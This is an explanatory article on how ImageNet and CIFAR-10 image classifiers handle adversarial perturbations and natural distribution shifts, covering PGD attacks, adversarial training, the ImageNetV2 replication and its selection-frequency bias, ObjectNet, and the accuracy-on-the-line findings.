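# How image classifiers generalise to new data despite adversarial examples

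## What are adversarial examples and distribution shifts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "garbage truck". Nearly all accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) set by training on labelled examples. These networks have two well-documented weaknesses. Someone with access to a network can make it mislabel a photograph by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A network also tends to make more mistakes on pictures that come from a different source than its training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. The two ideas need to be kept separate, because whether susceptibility to adversarial examples predicts trouble under distribution shift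 is an empirical question.

### Classifiers, test sets and accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The network receives each image as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries. The network converts them into a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

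Training usually measures how wrong the network is on an image with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, using the whole training set.

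A large network can memorise its training images, so researchers judge it on a test set of images from the same source that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public benchmark of resistance to attacks and image corruptions, lists an accuracy of 76.52% on ImageNet for an ordinary ResNet-50, a mid-sized network commonly used for comparison. The best result that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes from public leaderboards is 91.0%, from 2022.

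A test score of this kind measures performance only on images from the same source as the training images, which are in-distribution (ID). On its own, it guarantees nothing about performance on images from a different source, which are out-of-distribution (OOD).

### How to build an adversarial example

A small perturbation to a picture can change how a classifier labels it, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Christian Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) described them, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a quick method for making them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still cites both papers for the basic finding.

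An attacker keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. To work out how to change the image, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient has 150,528 numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases.

The attacker also needs a limit, since with unlimited changes anyone could paste in a different picture. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The commonest version caps the change to any single colour value and goes by the name of the ℓ∞ norm. For ImageNet the customary cap is 4/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may move up or down by at most four levels. (Other budgets cap the total change across the image, by the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and a network that resists one kind of budget need not resist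 another.)

Goodfellow and colleagues' recipe then takes one step. With x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the network and L for the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

A colour value of 120 with a positive gradient becomes 124, and a neighbouring value of 87 with a negative gradient becomes 83. The change depends only on the gradient's sign, not its size. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise it more, because every colour value would add as much to the loss as it could. The total rise would be ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values, which can be large even though each of the 150,528 colour values adds very little.

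Real networks are not straight-line functions, and the gradient at the original photograph goes out of date as the image moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and computing a fresh gradient before each. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of methods for making classifiers resist perturbations, gives the update in this form, with α for the step size:

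$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x'_k), y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. For the ℓ∞ budget this is mere clipping. Suppose the step size is two levels. The colour value that started at 120 goes to 122 and then to 124; another upward step would bring it to 126, so the projection returns it to 124. If its gradient later changes sign, it goes back down to 122. After the last step the attacker checks whether the network's label has changed. (Despite the name the method climbs, since the attacker wants a higher loss.)

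Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after a specified attack within a specified budget. The number means little without the attack and the budget, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one finds. Reznik and colleagues list a ResNet-101 that keeps 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, with the same budget and images. AutoAttack, the standard battery, combines two variants of PGD that set their own step size with a third gradient-based attack and a fourth that uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so every measured adversarial accuracy is an upper limit on what the network would keep against a perfect attacker.

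### Two kinds of error

Distribution shifts can be natural or synthetic. A natural shift consists of unmodified images collected in a different way, place or time. ImageNetV2, for example, is a set of new photographs that researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. A synthetic shift consists of existing images that have been altered. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise, blur, snow or compression damage to the ordinary test photographs at several levels of severity. These corruptions reduce the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from about 77% to 39.48%, according to a table by Croce and colleagues. No opponent chooses the corruptions, and the software applies them in the same way whichever network is being tested.

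An attack also alters existing images, so its output is a synthetic shift too, but a peculiar one, in that the alteration depends on the network under test. The difference is plainest in the formulas. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, define the aim of learning as the lowest expected loss over a source of labelled images, where "expected" means averaged over whatever the source supplies. Write P for the source of the training data and Q for a new source, and count each mistake as 1 and each correct label as 0. Then the error on shifted data and the worst-case error within the budget are

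$$E_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big] \qquad\qquad E_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

The formula on the left, for distribution shift, averages the error over images from the new source, so an image that fools the network adds to the error only in proportion to how often that source produces it. In the formula on the right, for adversarial examples, an opponent chooses a perturbation δ separately for each ordinary image. The image counts as a mistake if any allowed δ fools the network, however unlikely that δ would be in nature.

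If the opponent can change each colour value by up to four levels, each value can take up to nine settings, so one photograph with 150,528 colour values has up to 9 to the power of 150,528 altered versions, a number with more than 143,000 digits. A network could label almost all of them correctly and still have a worst-case error of 100%, if it mislabels at least one version of every photograph. A classifier can therefore fail on every photograph under attack but on only a modest share of photographs from a new source.

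The worst-case error puts an upper bound on the shifted error in one special case. If every image from the new source could be paired with an ordinary image of the same class no more than ε away, and the ordinary images kept their usual frequencies, then the shifted error could not exceed the worst-case error, because the opponent could have changed each ordinary image into the new image paired with it. Natural shifts fall outside this case, since a new photograph of another dog in another room differs from any given test photograph by far more than four levels per colour value. Even where the bound holds, the shifted error can be low when the worst-case error is high.

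### How vulnerable ImageNet classifiers are now

The main defence is adversarial training, which Wang and colleagues trace back to Goodfellow's 2014 paper. At each round of training the procedure attacks the current version of the network, usually with a few steps of PGD, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With θ for the weights, this is a minimum over a maximum:

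$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. A popular variant, TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's output on that image and on its attacked version. Both methods require considerable computation because each attack step needs another pass through the whole network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

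The table gives recent figures for ImageNet. All of them are for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 under AutoAttack.

| Classifier | Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.52% | 0.00% | Croce and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | adversarial training | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | adversarial training | 74.7% | 49.7% | Reznik and colleagues |
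| ConvNeXt-L | adversarial training | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | adversarial training | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | adversarial training plus a later modification | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The undefended network classifies none of the images correctly. Reznik and colleagues' four results come from a sample of 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the order of the top three rows by adversarial accuracy is unreliable.

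The MeanSparse figure is probably too high as well. Croce and colleagues' table lists the same model at 58.92%, probably because the benchmark also accepts attacks designed against a particular defence. For a related MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, the RobustBench leaderboard shows 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the best known value is 73.10%, after an attack adapted to the MeanSparse operator. Adapted attacks can lower a model's score in this way, so the numbers in the table are upper limits.

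Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has more or less stopped for now. In July 2026, Bunzel reported that it listed 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models, with a mean adversarial accuracy of 46.69%, and that the newest model on any of its lists was from 2024. Wang and colleagues reported the highest figure, 71.0%, in 2024 for a model outside that list. They scaled adversarial training up to a billion-parameter network and more than a billion captioned web images. Their result was 11.4 points above the previous record, but the network still misclassified nearly three in ten photographs when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to four levels.

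Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared each of the 30 models with the published accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training and found a mean loss of 8.52 points. The worst model lost 20.51 points, and the best gained 0.39. Some of this variation may reflect differences in training recipe, because Bunzel took the baselines from published model collections and papers instead of retraining them. The loss matters for the study of distribution shift because an intervention that lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs starts at a disadvantage on new ones.

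### The inference from one weakness to the other

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adversarial examples raise serious worries about the safety and trustworthiness of deep networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers both accidental perturbations, such as sensor noise and blur, and deliberate attacks, and describes the harm they can do as a serious obstacle to using these systems in the real world. Neither source concludes that a classifier that fails on changes people cannot see will be unreliable wherever the data change, though many people infer this when they first see an adversarial example.

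The inference has obvious appeal. It is also missing several steps. Spelled out, it seems to need something like the following.

1. The classifier errs after changes too small for a person to notice.
2. Some bridge leads from changes that an opponent chooses to changes that the world supplies. There are at least three candidates:
   - Chosen changes are reasonably typical of the ones that occur without an opponent.
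   - Difficulty grows with visible size, so a classifier that fails on an invisible change must do worse on a visible one, such as a new camera or a new country.
   - Both failures have one cause. The classifier relies on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and these same patterns stop predicting the label when the source changes.
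3. What people can and cannot see is the right yardstick for what ought to matter to a classifier. (This assumes, among other things, that people are themselves immune to such perturbations.)
4. The resulting loss of accuracy is large enough, across most shifts, to deserve the word "unreliable".

For undefended classifiers, the evidence for the opening premise is overwhelming, as the 0.00% in the table illustrates. The argument therefore depends on the bridge, and only one of the three candidates for it has to hold. The idea that chosen changes are typical is doubtful, because the maximum in the formulas selects untypical ones. A common cause is more plausible, because it could be true even if no attack-like perturbation ever occurred in nature.

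If adversarial robustness carries over to distribution shifts, classifiers with higher adversarial accuracy should lose less accuracy when the source of the images changes, and adversarial training should improve accuracy on new photographs. A fair test has to account for differences in ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness does this by measuring the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. At the customary perturbation budget, undefended classifiers score at or near zero under attack, so these scores cannot be used to rank them. Any comparison has to include adversarially trained networks or use much smaller budgets.

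## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on newly collected photographs?

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each with the same source of pictures, the same classes and the same instructions to labellers as the original. Every existing classifier they tried was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If test scores mean what people usually take them to mean, accuracy should have stayed about the same.

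### Making the test sets a second time

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009 and contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for some 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues drew on the same collection, which still held plenty of pictures that CIFAR-10 had not used. They first traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word. This mattered because the most common word behind the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new set with the usual civilian aircraft would have differed from the old one for that reason alone. One researcher then picked about 9,000 candidates after looking at the existing pictures for each word, and another removed the unclear ones. From the rest they sampled 2,000 pictures in the original proportions, excluding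 near-duplicates of anything in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set, CIFAR-10.1, was complete.

For ImageNet, the researchers returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and took candidate pictures from roughly the same years as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a definition of a class and a grid of 48 candidates, and ticked every picture that belonged to the class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some pictures from the original test set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for the old pictures too. For each class, they chose ten new pictures with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. If four in ten of the old pictures in a class fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new pictures came from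 that range. The researchers checked for wrong labels by hand, and the resulting 10,000 photographs became ImageNetV2.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best network of the time, from 78.3% to 67.0% for the widely used ResNet-152, and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning. The best CIFAR-10 network lost less, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%, though its error rate nearly tripled. An older method that does not use deep learning fell from 85.6% to 73.1% on CIFAR-10. The same group's first report, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), had put the CIFAR-10 loss at 4 to 10 percentage points.

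### Had researchers worn out the old test set?

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on these two test sets for almost ten years, keeping the designs that scored well. Done often enough, this can fit the whole field's classifiers to the particular pictures in the test set, a problem called adaptive overfitting. This was the obvious possible explanation for the loss of accuracy on new photographs.

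Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts to see where it could come from. Write A for accuracy, S for the old test set and S′ for the new one, with P and Q again for the old and the new source. Then

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_P) + (A_P - A_Q) + (A_Q - A_{S'})$$

A_S − A_P is the inflation from reusing the old test set, A_P − A_Q is the effect of a difference between the sources, and A_Q − A_{S′} is random sampling error. Sampling error cannot account for much, since with 10,000 pictures the 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point either way.

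Recht and colleagues found that later classifiers lost less accuracy on new pictures than earlier ones. Reuse of the test set should have the opposite effect, because later designs come out of more rounds of tuning on the same pictures and so should have the most inflated scores. Each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.7 on CIFAR-10.1, and the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. This nearly straight-line relation has since been studied in its own right. The results don't rule out the possibility that reuse inflated every classifier's score by the same amount. Testing that would require pictures from the original collection that had been kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either benchmark.

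They also tried several duller explanations on CIFAR-10:

- About 800 of the 10,000 old test pictures were near-duplicates of other pictures in the dataset, and classifiers got almost all of them right. For a classifier with 93% accuracy this explains about 0.6 points of a loss of 8 or 9.
- Retuning the training settings raised accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8% at best.
- Adding half of the new set to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another.
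- A network trained to tell old test pictures from new ones reached 53.1%, when guessing gives 50%.

So the difference between the two sets is subtle, or at least a network cannot learn it from a few thousand examples. People did not find the new pictures harder either. Nine graduate students labelled the roughly 5% of each set that classifiers most often got wrong, and on average scored 0.8 points higher on the new pictures. The trial was small, with only 115 new pictures, and the paper calls it preliminary.

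### Noise in the choice of pictures

That leaves a difference between the sources, which Recht and colleagues suspected came from how the pictures were selected. They had assembled two other versions of ImageNetV2 from the same pool of Flickr candidates. One used pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently ticked pictures in each class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched version, 3.2 points lower on the 0.7 version and 2.1 points higher on the top-ten version. The labels are correct in all three sets, but changing the selection rule shifts accuracy by up to 14 points. That is about the range in accuracy across all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) that they tested.

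The accuracy loss on the matched version is surprising, because its average selection frequency was 0.73, against 0.71 for the old pictures. If anything, the new pictures should have been slightly easier.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would tick a picture, and the noise is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. ImageNet's makers had already filtered the old pictures for high agreement, but nobody had filtered the Flickr candidates. A Flickr candidate with a high estimate therefore has a fair chance of being a mediocre picture that scored well by luck, while an old ImageNet picture with the same estimate is more likely to be as good as it looks, or better. As a result, matching on these estimates tends to pair ImageNet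 pictures with Flickr pictures that workers in general would tick less often.

Their analogy is a pile of fair coins and a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you toss every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, you will keep roughly one fair coin in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, so only new tosses can tell them apart.

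Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple model of the effect. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency and n the number of workers who see it. Suppose that the Flickr pool follows a Beta(α, β) distribution and ImageNet a Beta(α+1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher frequencies. The matched set then comes out as a mixture:

$$p_{\text{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

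With α and β both equal to 2, the values they use for illustration, ten workers produce a set made up of 71% the kind of photographs the researchers wanted and 29% unfiltered Flickr photographs. Forty workers would reduce the unfiltered share to 9%. The model is very simplified, but it shows why adding workers reduces the problem without fully eliminating it.

They then measured all the ImageNetV2 pictures and a sample of the old ones again, with 40 workers per picture. The old pictures scored 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new pictures, which had appeared to be two points ahead, were more than four points behind. Both scores are higher than in 2019, probably because the new study screened its workers. The same bias appeared in the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' votes per picture instead of ten, the loss in accuracy grew from 12 points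 to 14.

To correct for the bias, they reweighted the new pictures so that their selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old ones. With the uncorrected frequencies from the 40 votes, the accuracy loss was 5.7 points. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, reduced it to 4.6 points, and fitting a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By the last estimate, selection accounts for 8.1 of the original 11.7 points.

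The correction also weakens part of the case against adaptive overfitting. After the correction, each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponds to a gain of 1.01 points on the new one, plus or minus 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better classifiers lose less accuracy on new photographs. They still do not lose more, as they would if adaptive overfitting were occurring in its usual form.

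Engstrom and colleagues suggest several explanations for the remaining 3.6 points without choosing between them. Their model ignores that some workers select images more readily than others, so the true remainder may be even smaller. Standards may also have changed between the two collections, since the old pictures have satisfied judges from both the late 2000s and the replication, while the new ones have satisfied only the later judges. The photographs themselves may also differ, or the classifiers may have overfitted somewhat.

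Classifiers still make many more mistakes on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but the correction changes the explanation. Before 2020, classifiers seemed to do worse on a faithful copy of their own test set, and nobody could say why. According to the corrected figures, the copy was less faithful than it seemed. It contained more pictures on which people disagree with the label, and classifiers do worse on those pictures.

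### Pictures with more than one right answer

One reason for such disagreement is that a photograph of a desk may also show a monitor and a keyboard, and ImageNet has classes for all three. The benchmark accepts only one label per picture, so a classifier that answers "monitor" when the official label is "desk" counts as wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 and gave two labels to 23.85% of the pictures and more than two to another 24.03%. Classifiers consistently scored higher on the pictures with a single label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of the accuracy drop to ImageNetV2's larger share of pictures with multiple labels, rather than to classifier errors.

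Low selection frequency and multiple labels probably overlap a good deal, so adding their effects together would be a mistake. For example, a worker looking for desks may well skip a picture in which the desk is half hidden under computer equipment.

There is also evidence that neither explanation fully accounts for the drop. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people on ImageNet's classes. Trained labellers annotated 40,000 pictures from the old and new test sets with every label that applied, and the researchers then measured how well the five people did on the full 1,000-class task. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which follows their recommendations, describes a scoring method that leaves out problematic pictures, accepts any prediction the annotators marked as correct or unclear, and averages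 accuracy over classes. Under this method, a classifier that answers "monitor" for the cluttered desk is not marked wrong.

The five people were equally accurate on the two test sets, but every classifier was less accurate on ImageNetV2. On the 590 object classes, people led the best classifier by 4 points on the original pictures and by 10 on ImageNetV2 (one version of the paper gives 11). If people's accuracy on these classes also held steady, the best classifier of 2020 lost about six points on them, under a scoring rule that accepts any of a picture's correct labels.

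The new pictures in ImageNetV2 are harder for Mechanical Turk workers but no harder for trained labellers, possibly because the two groups had different tasks and preparation. The workers scanned a grid of 48 pictures with only a definition and a Wikipedia link to guide them, while the trained labellers had studied the classes over a year-long project. A picture that makes a hurried worker hesitate may not trouble someone who knows what to look for. If this explanation is right, the classifiers are partly to blame for their lost accuracy, since a well-prepared person can overcome the extra difficulty. The human evidence comes from only five people, which is enough to establish that the new test set is fair to trained labellers but far too few to show how people in general would do.

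Shankar and colleagues also warned that direct comparisons of accuracy may overstate how well machines do. In 2020 only the latest classifiers matched the best of the five people over all 1,000 classes, and anyone who claimed parity based on the old test set would have missed the wider gap on the new one.

### Chairs on their sides

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, was meant to differ from ImageNet in particular respects, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble it. Photographs on the internet show chairs upright, from the front and in rooms where chairs belong, and a classifier can use these regularities to recognise chairs. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) describes how Mechanical Turk workers used a phone app to photograph household objects for ObjectNet in varied rotations, from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. The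 set has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It is only for testing, and its licence forbids fine-tuning a classifier on it.

The first reported result was a drop of 40 to 45 points from ImageNet accuracy.

Borji thought this figure mixed two problems. ImageNet pictures mostly show one object, often close up, while ObjectNet pictures tend to be cluttered. A classifier has to return one label for the whole scene, with no indication of which object the label refers to. So he cropped each of the 18,574 pictures in the categories the two datasets share to a box around the labelled object, and ran six well-known networks on the crops. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 points over the published figures. It rose by 20 to 30 points over his own runs on the full pictures, but those runs had scored below the published ones, possibly because he did not average over several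 altered copies of each picture, as the original study may have done. The most visible gain was in accuracy on bananas, which rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

In the first version of the analysis in *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) added the largest gain, 30 points, to the best published results, and accuracy was still at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Problems with the dataset account for some of this gap. Borji found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and a tennis racket and a shovel that he considered extremely difficult for anyone to recognise. The original study estimated human accuracy at around 95%, but this came from a pilot in which people named the objects present in a scene, which is easier than naming one isolated object.

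Borji's crops show that a good part of the reported drop in accuracy comes from clutter rather than odd angles. Whether that part should count against a classifier depends on the use. Someone who sorts product photographs can crop them first, but a kitchen robot receives the whole scene, so the larger drop, measured without cropping, is the one relevant to its owner.

### Sketches, renditions and figures from 2026

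Two further test sets keep the object classes but change the style of the images. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions in 200 classes (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026, *STAMP*). Texture, colour and background often help identify an object in a photograph but can be missing or misleading in a drawing, so both sets are much further from the training data than ImageNetV2.

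*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for these sets. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, turns a picture and each class name into vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Huang and colleagues tested a base-size version, ViT-B/16, unmodified and then with 23 methods that adjust the model or its predictions during testing, using only the unlabelled test pictures. None of these results involves fine-tuning on ImageNet labels.

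| Test set | What changes | Accuracy when introduced | CLIP in 2026, zero-shot | CLIP in 2026, best adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, for comparison | nothing | 82.9% (best network in the 2019 study) | 66.72% | 71.12% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | new pictures from the same source | 95.5% (best network; 98.4% on the original) | – | – |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, same procedure | 72.2% (best network) | 60.86% | 64.01% |
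| ObjectNet | viewpoint, rotation and background | 40–45 points below ImageNet | – | – |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches instead of photographs | – | 46.08% | 52.06% |
| ImageNet-R | artistic renditions, 200 classes | – | 73.98% | 79.30% |

The early figures come from Recht and colleagues and from Borji. A dash means the works named here contain no comparable number. The best adaptation method differs from row to row.

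The useful comparison is between CLIP's score on a shifted set and its score on ordinary ImageNet. CLIP loses 20.6 points on sketches and 5.9 on ImageNetV2, where classifiers trained on ImageNet lost about twice as much in 2019. The usual explanation for the smaller loss is CLIP's broader training data. The ImageNetV2 row does not show a decline since 2019, because the 2019 network was trained on ImageNet's own labels and CLIP was not. The CLIP figures are also well below what current systems can reach, since the best ImageNet result on Bunzel's list is 91.0%.

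CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but the two scores are not directly comparable because choosing among ImageNet-R's 200 classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. Measuring the change in accuracy would require CLIP's ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes.

Adaptation raises accuracy but does little to narrow the gap. The method with the best ImageNetV2 result learns a small correction to the numbers that represent each class name. It adds 3.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 3.6 on ordinary ImageNet. Across all 23 methods, the gap between the two sets ranges from 5.1 to 7.9 points. The gap narrows slightly more for sketches, where the best method reduces it from 20.6 points to 19.1.

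## Can performance after a shift be predicted from the original test set?

Classifiers score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changes, so someone choosing between two of them could nearly always have picked the better one from their ImageNet scores. Later studies checked this on thousands of models and many more shifts. For a good number of those shifts, scores on the original test set predict which model will do better on the new data. They don't predict on their own how well that model will do, and for some shifts they predict very little.

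### The scatter plot and the probit scale

Researchers usually study this question with a scatter plot in which each dot is a model. The horizontal axis shows ID accuracy and the vertical axis shows OOD accuracy, so a model equally accurate on both lies on the diagonal. For ImageNetV2, all the dots lie below the diagonal, close to a single line.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that the dots fit a straight line better when accuracy is plotted on a probit scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a line in ordinary percentages has to stop or bend somewhere. The probit scale has no upper limit. It replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, is about eleven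 times as long on this scale as the step from 50% to 51%.

The trend is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + b$$

For ImageNetV2, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a slope a of 0.946 and an intercept b of −0.309 to 50 networks. Take a network with 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet. On the probit scale that is 0.950. Multiplying by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.590, which converts back to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues measured exactly that figure for the best network of 2019. For AlexNet, with 56.5% on ImageNet, the same sum gives 43.9%, and the measured value was 44.0%. (Some of these networks may be among the 50 behind the fit, so this illustrates the line rather than testing it.)

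Whether better classifiers lose less accuracy on new data also depends partly on the scale used. For CIFAR-10.1, the line fitted on the probit scale has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. It predicts 87.9% accuracy on the new pictures for a classifier with 95% on the original test set, and 89.6% for one with 96%. This matches the gain of 1.7 points per point of original accuracy that Recht and colleagues reported. As classifiers improve, the loss shrinks in percentage points but grows on the probit scale, because the slope is below 1.

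### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, running over 100,000 test-set evaluations. The table shows how well a straight line on the probit scale fits the results for a selection of their shifts. R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance between models that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
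|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, new pictures from the same source | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects (estimating pose) | The same objects with altered light and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
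| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite and wildlife rows matter most because those shifts come from real uses of image classification, and nobody built them to resemble the training data. The fit is nearly as tight for satellite images as for ImageNetV2, but it is looser for wildlife images, where models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from the rest.

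On CIFAR-10, even logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour methods (which copy the label of the most similar training picture) fall on the same line as deep networks. Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time: model size, training settings, the number of passes through the training data before testing, and the amount of training data, using random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. R² stayed at 0.99 in each case. These changes move a model along the line but not off it, so a network trained on a tenth of the data does worse on both test sets by the amounts the line predicts.

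They conjectured from this that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the line gives the OOD accuracy of any model trained in the ordinary way on the ID training set alone to within one percentage point. This excludes pretrained models, whose accuracy sometimes deviates from the line.

Some datasets are exceptions too. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, R² was only 0.44, and on tumour slides from a new hospital they found no precise trend. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports a "knee" in the plot for this set. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that point accuracy rises steeply, because the pictures were selected against that particular model.

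Accuracy under deliberate attack does not follow this trend either, because it depends far more on whether a network had adversarial training than on its ID accuracy. A high ImageNet score predicts a high ImageNetV2 score but not high accuracy under attack.

### Why theory did not predict a line

The classical results on learning under distribution shift limit how far apart the two accuracies can be. With D for the original source and D′ for the new one, they have the form

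$$|\mathrm{acc}_{D}(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq d(D, D')$$

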